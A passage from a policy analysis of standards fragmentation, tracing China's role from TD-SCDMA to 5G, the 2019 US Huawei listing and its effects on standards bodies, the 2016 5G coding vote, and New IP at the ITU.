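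TD-SCDMA matches the outcome in the previous section's example where third countries follow A and users in B are left with a small network. China's very large home market and determined government weren't enough to attract other countries. That should reassure supporters of exclusion somewhat, since it suggests a rival's alternative may not spread. But TD-SCDMA was late and didn't work very well. A Chinese standard that arrived on time and performed as well as its competitors might do much better, especially now that Chinese companies are far stronger.

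China developed TD-SCDMA while it had access to the international process, which means that industrial policy alone can produce a separate standard.

### One 4G family and one 5G standard

The separate standards began to merge in the fourth generation. *Economic Impact of Technology Standards Annexes* (2018), part of a report that Qualcomm commissioned, lists only two 4G standards, LTE and WiMAX, and neither belongs to one region. LTE came in two versions. One used separate frequencies for sending and receiving. The other, TD-LTE, alternated between the two on the same frequencies, as TD-SCDMA had done. China led the development of TD-LTE. Gong and Zhang report that operators elsewhere mostly chose the version with separate frequencies, but Chinese operators used it too.

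China's preference had survived as an option within a common standard, which was much cheaper than having separate standards. ETSI had planned for something similar in 1998, when it asked for a design that would make it easy to build phones for both methods. Optional modes add some complexity, but manufacturers can build both methods into one device and sell it everywhere.

5G had a single global standard. 3GPP approved the specification for stand-alone 5G networks on 14 June 2018, and operators began commercial service in 2019. Chinese companies helped write the standard. They held 9 of 53 chair and vice-chair positions in 3GPP in December 2012 and 11 of 58 in December 2017. Companies fought over the details, including in a 2016 vote on 5G coding, but the losers stayed with the common standard.

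China's inclusion doesn't fully explain this convergence, because China also had a seat at the ITU when it developed TD-SCDMA. The difference was that Chinese companies had since become good enough to get what they wanted from a shared standard. *Power Shifts in International Standardization* (Passalacqua, 2023) compared six technological powers across 3G, 4G and 5G and found that the most reliable route to a leading role combined strong innovation, a large economy and a close partnership between government and industry. When China developed TD-SCDMA, it had the government's support, but its technology was not yet strong enough.

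China probably learned from the failures too. Voo and Creemers describe later draft regulations that called for domestic standards to be based on international ones, and they interpret these as a response to the costs of pursuing separate standards. The drafts came too late to explain 5G, but they are consistent with China having learned that lesson.

Access to 3GPP may still have been necessary, even if not sufficient, because Chinese companies could hardly have put so much of their technology into 5G from outside it. By December 2024 they had declared about 41 percent of the patent families disclosed to ETSI as essential to 5G. Declared patents aren't always essential or valuable, but a share that large gives their owners a strong financial reason to want the whole world to keep using one standard.

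## What happened when the US restricted Huawei in 2019

In May 2019 the United States came close to barring a rival from standards work when it put Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, and the law firm Gesmer Updegrove (2020) counted more than 400 standards bodies in which Huawei took part.

The 2019 restriction is the closest thing to an experiment on exclusion, because it began on a known day and for a reason unrelated to the standards then under discussion. Huawei was accused of evading US sanctions by doing business with Iran, according to *Backfire* (2025), a report from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. So if companies suddenly behaved differently in standards meetings after that day, the restriction is a plausible cause.

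The 2019 listing was an imperfect test of exclusion. The US government was also excluding Huawei's equipment from American networks and urging allies to do the same, and within a year the pandemic had moved most meetings online. The listing was also an information-release ban, which limited what others could tell Huawei but did not remove the company from any standards body.

### Why a trade rule reached standards meetings

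On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List. Companies could still apply for a licence under US export rules to supply them, but the Bureau's policy was to refuse by default.

Standards meetings involve technology, even though participants ship no goods. The legal website ConsortiumInfo's *Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei* (2019) explains that the export rules define technology to include any information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Disclosing such information to a listed company counts as an export, even in an email or conversation outside the United States.

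There is a large exception for published information, meaning information that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. A finished standard usually qualifies. But according to ConsortiumInfo, virtually all the work on a standard takes place in members-only settings before publication. The exception may therefore not cover the drafts that engineers discuss at that stage.

Under the 2019 restrictions, an American engineer could post a design for reducing base stations' power use on a public website, even though Huawei could read it there. If she emailed the same design to a members-only working group that included someone from Huawei, she might have exported it illegally. Huawei's staff could still describe their own designs to the group. ConsortiumInfo advised standards bodies that they could listen to anything Huawei's staff wanted to say, but shouldn't answer their technical questions.

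The listing therefore disrupted closed groups more than open ones. Most open-source software projects faced little disruption because their code and discussions are public, but a consortium that shared its drafts only with paying members had a serious problem.

On 20 May the Bureau issued a temporary licence that allowed some dealings with Huawei for 90 days, including those necessary to develop 5G standards in a "duly recognized" body. The licence was meant to help, but by giving 5G work special permission, it raised the question of whether all other standards work was now illegal.

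### Suspensions and reversals in May and June

The best-known reaction came from the IEEE and concerned academic journals, not standards. On 22 May, the IEEE (2019) told its members that Huawei employees could still attend open conferences and submit papers, but couldn't see other authors' manuscripts until a journal had accepted them. This followed from the rule, since a manuscript under review is unpublished technical information. Huawei employees therefore couldn't review papers, because reviewers have to read manuscripts before acceptance.

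After the IEEE barred Huawei employees from editing and reviewing papers, ten Chinese professional societies protested in a joint letter (South China Morning Post, *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*, 2019). The China Computer Federation said it would suspend all dealings with the IEEE (Infosecurity Magazine, *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*). The US government then clarified that export controls didn't apply to the IEEE's publishing. On 2 June, 11 days after the ban, the IEEE replaced its statement and let Huawei employees edit and review again (IEEE, 2019).

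The IEEE's standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, had been much less strict. On 23 May it announced that Huawei could attend its public standards sessions, submit proposals and vote, and that other participants could discuss those proposals with Huawei there. It reasoned that the sessions were open to anyone who paid the fee or met its other nondiscriminatory criteria. For a little over a week, Huawei engineers could therefore help write the IEEE's Wi-Fi standard but couldn't review papers for its journals.

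Some industry consortia were more cautious. The SD Association, which writes the standards for memory cards, removed Huawei from its membership list. In a statement published by Android Authority, the Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies Wi-Fi products, said it had "temporarily restricted" Huawei's participation without revoking its membership. AppleInsider reported that Huawei had voluntarily left JEDEC, a semiconductor standards body. These restrictions were also short. By 30 May Huawei was back in the SD, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth groups, according to The Star's *Huawei's membership with SD, WiFi and Bluetooth alliances restored* (2019).

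Other standards groups were still unsure how to deal with Huawei. The trade journalist Kelly Hill, in *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions*, described a letter to the Commerce Department in which more than two dozen US-based groups wrote that some consortia had suspended Huawei and others had limited it to non-technical activities. The groups feared that future standards work would move elsewhere and that shutting out large companies could lead to competing standards and destructive "standards wars".

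The other letter came from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States at ISO. ANSI argued that the listing didn't affect open standards work at all, so the 5G exception was unnecessary. It relied on guidance the Treasury Department had given it about similar rules in 2012 and 2015. Well-informed organisations therefore read the same rule quite differently.

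### The August 2019 opinion

In August 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security added another 46 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List because it believed Huawei would otherwise use them to get around the restrictions (*Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List and Revision of Entries*, 2019). It also removed the exception for 5G standards work from the temporary licence. The Bureau's reason, which ANSI (2019) passed on to standards bodies, was that the existing export rules were enough to deal with this work.

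The US Bureau of Industry and Security published two pages of guidance, the *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019). Under it, companies needed a licence to disclose to Huawei any technology that US export rules covered and that wasn't already available to the public without restriction. This applied to disclosures in a non-public working group, committee meeting or presentation, by email, or through a closed document store, whether the group called itself an international standards body or a consortium.

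The opinion was also unclear on the most important question, whether it helped that the group intended to publish the result. One example prohibited sharing position papers "without the intent" of making the technology public, which implies that sharing them with that intent might be fine, but the examples about meetings and emails didn't mention intent. Kevin Wolf, an export lawyer quoted by FreightWaves, thought that most disclosures in international standards work were "clearly published" and that companies with good legal advice could carry on.

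A cautious company still had good reason to stay quiet. The IEEE warned in its guidance that violations could lead to heavy fines or prison, and even a small risk of prosecution can outweigh the benefit of explaining a proposal, since speaking up in one meeting rarely brings in much money.

*Standards Bodies Are Under Friendly Fire in the War on Huawei* (Schwartz, 2020) describes three main ways standards bodies had responded by May 2020. Some expelled Huawei. Some made all their meetings public, which discouraged companies that didn't want to reveal their plans publicly. Many kept Huawei and barred American companies from any work in which it was directly involved. Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, wrote that this third response left American companies silent while Huawei took part.

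The last response is almost the reverse of what people usually mean by exclusion, because American companies stopped talking after the US government restricted Huawei.

### Three rules that gradually exempted standards work

In April 2020 six Republican senators complained about the guidance. In June the Commerce Department withdrew it and issued a new rule. Companies could now disclose certain technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence, but only if the purpose was to help develop or revise a standard in a standards organisation. The exemption covered the less sensitive technology under the export rules, which meant technology that isn't on the government's main control list and technology controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.

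The government's stated reason for the rule was as much competitive as defensive. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage in Tech* (2020), Secretary Wilbur Ross said the United States "will not cede leadership in global innovation". The department described the rule as restoring the situation before Huawei's listing, but only for standards work. Companies still needed a licence to sell the same technology to Huawei.

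One gap in the rule was its definition of a standards body, which came from a government circular about how federal agencies use standards. Gesmer Updegrove pointed out that this definition required an appeals process and a balance of interests, which some consortia lacked and which had nothing to do with whether technology would be published. Another gap was that the exemption left out most encryption technology, so engineers could discuss many parts of a standard freely but still had to be careful about some of the parts that protect its users.

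The third gap was that the rule covered only Huawei. In August 2021 Nokia suspended its technical work in the O-RAN Alliance, a group that writes specifications for mobile network equipment. It did so because the US had restricted three of the alliance's Chinese members, Kindroid, Phytium and Inspur, according to RCR Wireless' *Nokia pauses work with O-RAN Alliance, citing national security concerns* (2021). Nokia is Finnish, but US export rules can apply to foreign technology that is mixed with American technology. Nokia resumed the work after the alliance changed its documents and procedures, TechRadar's *Nokia resumes work with the O-RAN Alliance* reported.

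In September 2022 the Bureau extended the exemption to everyone on the Entity List whose restrictions came from the list's standard provision, and expanded it to cover software and some encryption technology. It also replaced its definition of a standards body with one of a "standards-related activity", which could take place anywhere as long as the participants intended to publish the resulting standard. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, a commentary from another Washington think tank, attributes the change to industry complaints that companies were limiting or giving up standards work to avoid breaking the law by accident.

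The government's reasoning had shifted by the time the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022). The Bureau described any obstacle to American influence in standards development as a national security threat in itself, and judged this threat greater than the risk of releasing some low-level technology to listed companies.

Companies still had to check who else was attending a meeting. The exemption didn't cover the more than 400 organisations that the government had added to the list under other provisions since June 2020. It also didn't cover companies restricted as military users, or the broader restrictions on Russia and Belarus. One organisation told the Bureau that its lawyers probably wouldn't let it attend any meeting where a listed company might be present.

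The July 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, largely solved this by removing qualifying disclosures from the scope of the export rules. Previously, a disclosure to a listed company was still an export, though it didn't need a licence. Now it matters much less who receives a qualifying disclosure. The rule also covers work on published standards, including testing products for compliance, and on standards that governments make compulsory.

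The Bureau's stated reason was again that the danger of losing American influence "far outweighs" the danger of releasing low-level technology. One of its examples was the UN body that sets safety standards for civil aircraft, in which both Russian and American regulators take part. The Bureau didn't want export controls to weaken American influence there.

The 2024 rule kept two limits that could matter for AI. More sensitive technology still needs a licence, and the exemption applies only to a standard that is published or that the participants intend to publish. The exemption would therefore not cover a group working on a confidential test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, even if the test's purpose was safety.

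The US government has been much stricter about trade with Huawei than about standards work. It revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to sell to the company in May 2024, and Microsoft's expired in March 2025. ITIF still described the 2022 standards exemption as permanent in October 2025. However, the exemption doesn't cover product testing, and in May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission barred Chinese laboratories that it considered security risks from testing American electronics. Chinese experts may therefore be able to help write tests that some Chinese laboratories aren't allowed to carry out.

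### Did American companies lose influence?

The claim that American companies held back rests mostly on statements by the companies and their trade groups. Of the 22 relevant comments the Bureau received on its 2020 rule, 18 came from associations and other industry organisations, three from companies and one from an individual. Most commenters said companies were still uncertain about taking part. In 2024 the Bureau wrote that companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and that these bodies had begun to see the United States as a less attractive place to meet.

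This evidence deserves some weight, particularly because two administrations from different parties accepted it and changed their own policy. But the Bureau seems to have relied heavily on accounts from industry, which wanted an exemption. Despite its dramatic title, ITIF's *Huawei Trade Ban Killed America's Voice in Global Standard Setting Organizations* (2020) gives no count of missed meetings or withdrawn proposals.

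No public count of attendance or proposals before and after May 2019 isolates the effect of the listing. Huawei reported submitting 385 proposals on 5G security to 3GPP in 2019 and 253 in 2020, figures that the European standards project SESEC reproduced. The drop of about a third could have come from the pandemic or from the normal cycle of 5G work, and the figures don't measure participation by American companies.

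The best evidence comes from a doctoral dissertation on 3GPP, *The Ripple Effects of Technology Outflow Restrictions on an International Ecosystem* (Chen, 2023). Chen studied how the sanctions changed the relative influence of Huawei and American companies, and found that rules meant to protect American technology reduced American influence. This surprised Chen, who had expected the rules to do it no harm.

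A rival's relative influence can grow even if it does nothing new. Suppose 3GPP accepts 100 proposals, 30 from American companies and 20 from Huawei. If the American companies hold back ten of theirs and nothing else changes, their share falls from 30 percent to about 22 percent, and Huawei's rises from 20 percent to about 22 percent.

Chen also found that companies responded to the political risk by "huddling", Chen's term for working more with others from their own country. This is a mild kind of fragmentation in which everyone still works on the same standard in the same organisation, but national groups become more important inside it. If that continued long enough, it could make a later split easier, because each group would be more used to working on its own.

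Companies from other countries gained some of the lost influence. Chen's *Who steps into the void* followed the proposals of 67 such companies through 535 meetings of 3GPP. Those that gained influence tended to be companies that could replace Huawei or the Americans technically, or that could pass information between the two sides. The second group worked a little like the converters discussed earlier. A government that silences its own companies may therefore benefit neutral companies as well as the rival.

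The US restrictions on Huawei did not split 5G into separate regional standards. In February 2021 the head of the Greater China office at the GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators, told the South China Morning Post that a geographic split was unlikely and that Chinese companies' participation had kept growing (*5G global standards won't split despite scrutiny of Chinese telecoms gear makers*, 2021). The official had an interest in sounding calm, but the prediction was right about 5G.

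Industry groups still warned of a split. In December 2021 the Telecommunications Industry Association wrote that the standards system "might split into pieces" if the government didn't change its controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Controls Contributing to Proliferation of Chinese Tech Standards, Industry Says* (2021). Washington did loosen the rules, so nobody can know whether a longer restriction would have split the system. The Huawei case is therefore fairly good evidence that a country loses some influence when it imposes an information-release ban, but much weaker evidence that such a ban causes fragmentation.

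### What Huawei built instead

Huawei replaced a great deal of American technology after 2019. It claimed that by 2023 it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. According to ITIF, its operating system, HarmonyOS, now runs on more than a billion devices.

HarmonyOS is weak evidence that exclusion creates rival standards. Huawei needed a new operating system because it lost access to Google's software, and it would have needed one even if every standards meeting had stayed open to it. It had also been preparing for possible American restrictions since about 2012, and HarmonyOS began as a backup plan. The listing probably sped up work already under way.

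NearLink, a short-range wireless standard that does many of the same jobs as Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, is closer to what critics predicted. In September 2020, 16 months after the listing, Huawei and other Chinese companies set up an alliance to develop it. Huawei began putting it in its phones and accessories in 2023. It still seems to be used mainly in Huawei's own products and in the Chinese market.

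The timing suggests that the suspensions of May 2019 may have helped prompt NearLink. Huawei was back in the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth groups within about two weeks, but it had learned that it could lose access almost overnight. However, China had promoted its own wireless standards since WAPI in 2003, so NearLink might well have appeared anyway.

NearLink has so far done little damage to compatibility. Huawei's NearLink phones also support Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, so their owners can still use ordinary headphones and networks. Supporting more than one standard in this way, known as multi-homing, keeps the burden of a second standard low for users. That burden would grow if important products began to support only NearLink.

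### How listing affects companies

ITIF argues that the restrictions backfired. It estimates that American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024, while Huawei's share of the world market for telecoms equipment rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent by 2024.

But according to the same report, Huawei's share of worldwide smartphone shipments fell from 20 percent in 2019 to almost nothing, and had recovered to only 4 percent by December 2024. Its revenue hadn't fully recovered either. WiredGov's *Huawei's 'Spare Tyre 2.0' and the Limits of US Sanctions* (2025) adds that the sanctions delayed a Huawei phone with a 5G chip by years. The listing failed to destroy Huawei, but it badly hurt one of its largest businesses.

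Research on larger groups of companies also finds damage. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones, using financial data from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. But it had no significant effect on solvency, so on average it made companies smaller without putting them out of business.

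Studies disagree about the effect on innovation. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found in the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling* that listed companies applied for 9.9 percent fewer patents than comparable companies, or 14 percent fewer when adjusted for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors. American companies that had worked with Chinese inventors also filed fewer patents after the US government sanctioned companies in their main field.

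Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025) got the opposite result in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*. They found that the Entity List increased both patent applications and research spending among companies traded on mainland China's stock exchanges. Albertson and colleagues mention several other recent studies that found more innovation after companies were added to the Entity List.

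The different samples may explain part of this. Publicly traded companies can probably raise money for research more easily than the average company in the World Bank study, which also included private ones. Cao and colleagues found that companies with many earlier patents suffered less, and Huawei had many. A company may also file more patents on substitutes for American parts while losing the partners who contributed to its best inventions. That would fit the larger fall in the World Bank's quality-adjusted figures.

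American suppliers responded differently to the restrictions. Bai and Li (2026) examined 545 suppliers of Huawei and similar companies from 2015 to 2023. Suppliers with good alternatives were more likely to stop selling to Huawei, while financially flexible companies that hadn't supplied it before were more likely to start. A single figure for lost sales doesn't show these differences, since some of the companies that left were the ones best able to do without Huawei's business.

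All these studies measure the effect of losing goods, software and research partners, not the effect of losing access to standards meetings, which is probably much smaller. If a government barred a company from drafting AI safety standards but kept trading with it, the company's revenue probably wouldn't fall by anything like 58 percent.

### Was the effect on standards just a mistake?

Supporters of the listing can argue that it should be judged by its stated aims, which were to punish Huawei's alleged sanctions violations and to keep sensitive technology from a company Washington considered a threat. Keeping Huawei out of standards work wasn't one of them. Schwartz accepts that the threat from Huawei is real and calls the effect on standards bodies unintended and entirely avoidable. On this view, the government needed a better exemption but had no reason to give up the restriction.

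This seems mostly right about the original listing. The temporary licence of May 2019 included an exception for 5G, so officials were already trying to protect at least some standards work. The successive exemptions left the other restrictions on Huawei in place, which shows that the US could exempt standards work without lifting the rest.

It is less convincing about the August 2019 opinion. By then standards groups had warned the Commerce Department in writing about the harm, but the Bureau still removed the 5G exception and issued a list of prohibited meetings and emails. Officials may have thought they were only explaining the law, but they could no longer claim ignorance of the side effect. An exemption that covered nearly everyone came only in July 2024, more than five years after the listing. ETSI has since cited the episode as a warning in arguing against the EU's proposed ban.

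The security benefit of restricting standards work was probably small. In both 2022 and 2024 the Bureau described the technology it exempted as low-level, and much of it would have appeared in published standards anyway. The restrictions also created some security risks. One organisation told the Bureau that if listed companies were shut out and developed competing standards, they might not disclose the vulnerabilities they found. Another wrote that the restrictions could deprive it of urgent information about cyberattacks. The Bureau had separately allowed companies to share vulnerability research with Huawei, but this permission didn't cover the many other companies on the list.

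The Huawei case provides almost no test of the fear that a rival would sabotage a standard. The listing restricted what information Huawei could receive, but in many standards bodies the company could still submit text, argue for it and vote. If its engineers had wanted to plant a flaw in a standard, the rule would have done little to stop them. It might even have helped them, because the American engineers best placed to notice the flaw may have been staying silent on their lawyers' advice.

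## Whether a large presence gives a rival control of a standard

Some American officials feared that a rival could capture a standards body by sending more engineers than anyone else, winning the chair positions and voting as a bloc until the body served its interests. A rival could do this without hiding a flaw in a standard, and the 2019 listing did little to limit it. Christopher Krebs, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, told the Senate in 2019 that people from Huawei and China Mobile in leadership positions might be able to steer 5G standards towards their own companies.

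Capture can mean forcing through a standard that others oppose or blocking one they want. Blocking takes much less power, so a rival could seriously obstruct a standards body without controlling it.

### Who attends and who chairs

For *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (2021), Baron and Kanevskaia collected 310,685 attendance records from meetings of 3GPP and the IETF between 1994 and 2019. They identified 43,209 individuals, worked out where each lived and who employed them, and recorded who had chaired working groups. The table shows their results for 2014 to 2017, with vice-chairs counted as chairs.

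| Place of residence | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 19% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| Europe | 34% | 59% | 25% | 30% |
| North America | 24% | 17% | 38% | 61% |

In both bodies, people living in China made up less than half as large a share of chairs as of attendees. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* added data on the IEEE's Wi-Fi group and found a similar gap. Chinese attendance was growing in all three bodies, but most attendees still came from Western countries.

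Huawei on its own looks much more powerful. European and American participants work for many different organisations, while a large share of the Chinese ones work for Huawei. In the most recent years of the data, Huawei sent the most people to each of the three bodies, which no company had done before. Its employees also held more than their share of chairs, but so did those of other large companies. Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm had many chairs at 3GPP, and Cisco had a leading position at the IETF.

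The table probably understates the influence of Chinese companies, because a Huawei engineer who lives in Sweden counts as European. This may help explain why Chinese companies held 19 percent of leadership positions at 3GPP in December 2017, when people living in China made up only 8 percent of chairs.

Baron and Kanevskaia also asked whether people become chairs because of who they are or who they work for, comparing each new chair with others who had attended recent meetings. Experience mattered a great deal. 3GPP's chairs had attended 113 of its meetings on average, compared with 57 for ordinary attendees. After accounting for experience, patents and the employer's general involvement in standards, working for one of the five most active companies gave no detectable advantage at 3GPP. It did give an advantage at the IETF, even though participants there are supposed to speak only for themselves.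 The results were broadly similar when they followed people who changed employers, including through mergers.

Qualcomm and Intel helped fund the research centre behind this work. Both compete with Huawei, so any funding bias probably wouldn't favour Huawei. The data end in 2019, which is a bigger limitation. Huawei's staff attend meetings more regularly than anyone else's, and the company has hired far more people with standards experience than its competitors. Since experience is the best predictor of who becomes a chair, Huawei's share of chairs has probably grown since 2019.

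The trend in China's presence at ISO and the IEC depends on the period. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* calls China the most active participant across the two and finds that its leadership positions have grown five- to 17-fold over a few decades. But China ran 75 committee secretariats in 2020, down from 88 in 2019, according to *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*.

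The chair of a standards committee can do harm. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1982, the chair and vice-chair of an American committee on boiler safety helped produce a letter suggesting that a new company's safety device was dangerous. The vice-chair worked for that company's main competitor, whose salesmen then showed the letter to customers. The court held the standards body liable. Everyone involved was American, so excluding foreigners would not have prevented the harm.

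### Why counts mislead

Attendance and chair positions are weak evidence of who changes a standard. Xu (2025) tried to measure this more directly in a Utrecht University thesis, *An NLP-Driven Analysis of Technical Contributions and Governance Influence in 5G*. Xu studied change requests, which are formal proposals to alter a specification, in Release 18 of 3GPP's 5G standard. There were too many to read by hand, so Xu defined four levels of impact, used the AI model GPT-4o to help label examples, and trained a smaller language model to classify the rest.

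Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson had the most technical influence at 3GPP, and China ranked first among countries. The United States often had more influence through chairs and similar roles than its technical work would suggest. If that is right, China's strength comes mainly from the amount of engineering it does, while the United States is stronger in procedure.

An impact score can't show whether a company controls a standard. A change that fixes a serious error may score highly even if every company wanted it, and a company could protect its own product with a change that looks minor.

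Counting a company's contributions is a simpler but worse measure of its influence. ITIF's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021) reports that Huawei had submitted 19,473 contributions on 5G by 2019 and Ericsson 15,072. 3GPP approved 30 percent of Huawei's and 34 percent of Ericsson's, or about 5,800 and 5,100 respectively. Huawei's lead is therefore 29 percent in submissions but 14 percent in approvals. Some counts also treat any edit to a proposal as a contribution, which rewards companies for submitting many small edits.

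Including vice-chairs in a count of leadership positions can change which side has more. Between 2011 and 2021, companies tied to China's regional partner in 3GPP held 11 chair and 26 vice-chair positions in the groups that design services and overall systems. Companies tied to the North American partner held 5 chair and 50 vice-chair positions. The companies tied to China's partner therefore held more chairs but fewer positions in total, 37 compared with 55.

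Patent ownership is no clearer a sign of control. Studies have named Huawei, Samsung, Qualcomm, Ericsson or Nokia as the leading owner of essential 5G patents, depending on the method. Huawei has a large patent count, but royalties suggest a different ranking. ITIF cites estimates that Qualcomm could collect up to $16.25 per phone and Ericsson $5, while Huawei planned to charge $2.50. Royalties don't show control either, because a patent owner can earn them from a standard that everyone freely chose on its merits.

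### The 2016 decision on 5G coding

Disputed decisions are better evidence of control than any of these counts. The best-known dispute in 5G was over channel coding, which adds extra bits to a radio signal so that the receiver can find and correct errors caused by noise. The simplest method is to send every bit three times and have the receiver take the majority value, but that triples the amount of data. Better codes correct errors with far fewer extra bits.

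One candidate, low-density parity check (LDPC), dates from the 1960s. It encodes the data so that each of many small groups of bits contains an even number of ones. If noise wipes out one bit in a group, the receiver can work it out from the others. That bit may also belong to other groups, so recovering it can help the receiver recover more bits.

Huawei wanted polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan introduced in 2009. Austin explains in *Transmitting Data with Polar Codes* that they can reach the highest possible rate of reliable transmission over an important class of channels. They work by making some bits more reliable and others less. Suppose each transmitted bit has a 50 percent chance of getting lost, and the sender wants to send two bits, *a* and *b*. It transmits their sum (counting 1 + 1 as 0) and then *b*. The receiver needs both transmissions to work out *a*, so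 it succeeds 25 percent of the time. But if it already knows *a*, either transmission reveals *b*, so it succeeds 75 percent of the time. Repeating this step many times makes some positions almost perfectly reliable and others almost useless. The sender puts its data in the reliable positions and fills the rest with values the receiver already knows.

Support didn't follow national lines at first. When 3GPP's radio group met in Gothenburg in August 2016, the Chinese companies ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo supported LDPC. Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telecom Italia supported polar codes, along with Huawei and some Chinese operators. Ericsson and others wanted to combine LDPC with the turbo codes used in 4G.

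In October the group met in Lisbon to choose a code for the data channel, which carries users' calls, web pages and videos. Polar codes were still new, and AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), a paper co-signed by Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC and Sony, warned that nobody had yet built a commercial version and that doing so carried significant risk. According to TechNode (2018), only Huawei voted for polar codes alone. Most Chinese manufacturers wanted a mixture of LDPC and polar codes, and Lenovo voted for LDPC alone. The group chose LDPC at about three in the morning, but only for large blocks of data, according to a Lenovo vice president's account in China Policy's *global 5G standards*.

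The group met again in Reno, Nevada, from 14 to 18 November. After discussing its differences with Huawei, Lenovo now supported polar codes. WIRED's *Huawei, 5G, and the Man Who Conquered Noise* (2020) describes the compromise reached in another late-night session. LDPC would protect users' data, and polar codes would protect the control channel, whose short messages manage how that data moves. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by analysts who attended, called this "an agreement of sorts".

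Huawei therefore won the control channel, which every 5G phone needs, but lost the channel that carries most of the traffic. It also doesn't own polar codes outright. A rough patent search in ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* (2022) found that Huawei held about 23 percent of granted polar-code patents and that Qualcomm led in pending applications.

The compromise also seems to have worked technically. In February 2026, 3GPP's study of coding for 6G used both LDPC and polar codes as its starting point, according to ZTE's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026).

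### The 2018 backlash against Lenovo

The votes attracted little public attention in China until details began spreading online on 9 May 2018. The United States had recently cut off ZTE's access to American technology, and ZTE had suspended its main operations. Caixin Global's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018) describes how critics attacked Lenovo as unpatriotic for supporting an American-backed code over Huawei's.

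On 16 May Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, and two other executives published an open letter. Liu wrote that he and Huawei's founder agreed that Chinese companies "should be united", according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash*. Huawei confirmed in a statement that Lenovo and its subsidiary Motorola Mobility had voted for its proposal in the second round.

Lenovo switched its vote in November 2016, 18 months before the backlash. The backlash therefore can't have caused the switch, although Defense One (2021) reported a speaker's claim that it did. A company might also have had ordinary commercial reasons to accept polar codes in Reno, since LDPC had already been chosen for the most important part of the data channel.

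But national loyalty does seem to have affected Lenovo's decision. According to a Beijing News commentary republished by China Daily, the letter said that Lenovo's first vote reflected its own technology and patents, while its second took account of the development of China's industry as a whole. The vice president quoted by China Policy, however, said that such debates were mainly about technology and companies' interests.

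The Lenovo affair is stronger evidence that Chinese companies faced pressure in later votes than that they voted as a bloc in 2016. Lenovo eventually voted with Huawei and still had to defend itself publicly for not doing so sooner. After that, any Chinese company considering a vote against Huawei would have known it might face similar criticism. The pressure also came from ordinary people online, so the government may not need to order companies to support Huawei.

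### "New IP" and a body where governments vote

Governments themselves vote at the ITU, so a state can promote its technology more directly there than at 3GPP. In September 2019 Huawei, Chinese state-owned operators and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU develop "New IP", a replacement for the basic protocol that carries data across the internet. They argued that the existing protocol couldn't guarantee the speed and reliability that future uses such as holograms would need.

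The IETF, which maintains the existing protocol, saw no need to replace it and said engineers could extend what they already had. Western governments and campaigners feared that New IP would make it easier for states to control what people do online. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* notes that critics also saw the proposal as an attack on a system in which governments don't control internet standards.

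Leadership positions at the ITU did not give China enough control to get New IP adopted. A Chinese official, Zhao Houlin, had led the ITU since 2015, as 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker* recounts. People from Huawei had also chaired important ITU groups, including ones on AI. But the ITU usually works by general agreement, and determined opposition from Western governments and internet engineers seems to have been enough to stop the plan.

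The case is only partly reassuring, because some of the ideas later came back under other names and opponents had to keep paying attention. Pollock and Taylor (2022) write in *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies* that China's skilful use of procedure at first caught democratic countries "napping". They argue that a good response needs cooperation between governments and the engineers in bodies such as the IETF, two groups that haven't always got along.

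Equal votes also make the ITU attractive to lobby, because a small country that builds little equipment has the same vote as one that builds a lot. China has signed agreements on standards with countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and could try to turn those relationships into votes. Manufacturers can ignore an ITU standard they dislike, but some African and Asian governments write ITU standards into their regulations, so a captured ITU could matter a good deal in those countries.

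Western companies may have made this easier by neglecting the ITU. They prefer industry-run bodies, and *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* suggests that their lack of interest left openings that Chinese companies quickly filled. Since expelling a rival isn't feasible, taking part is probably the best defence at the ITU.

### How voting rules limit a bloc

Some rules limit a bloc's power without expelling anyone. Under the 3GPP working procedures (2026), groups should try to reach consensus, meaning that no important party sustains its opposition on a substantial issue. If they fail, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast to pass.

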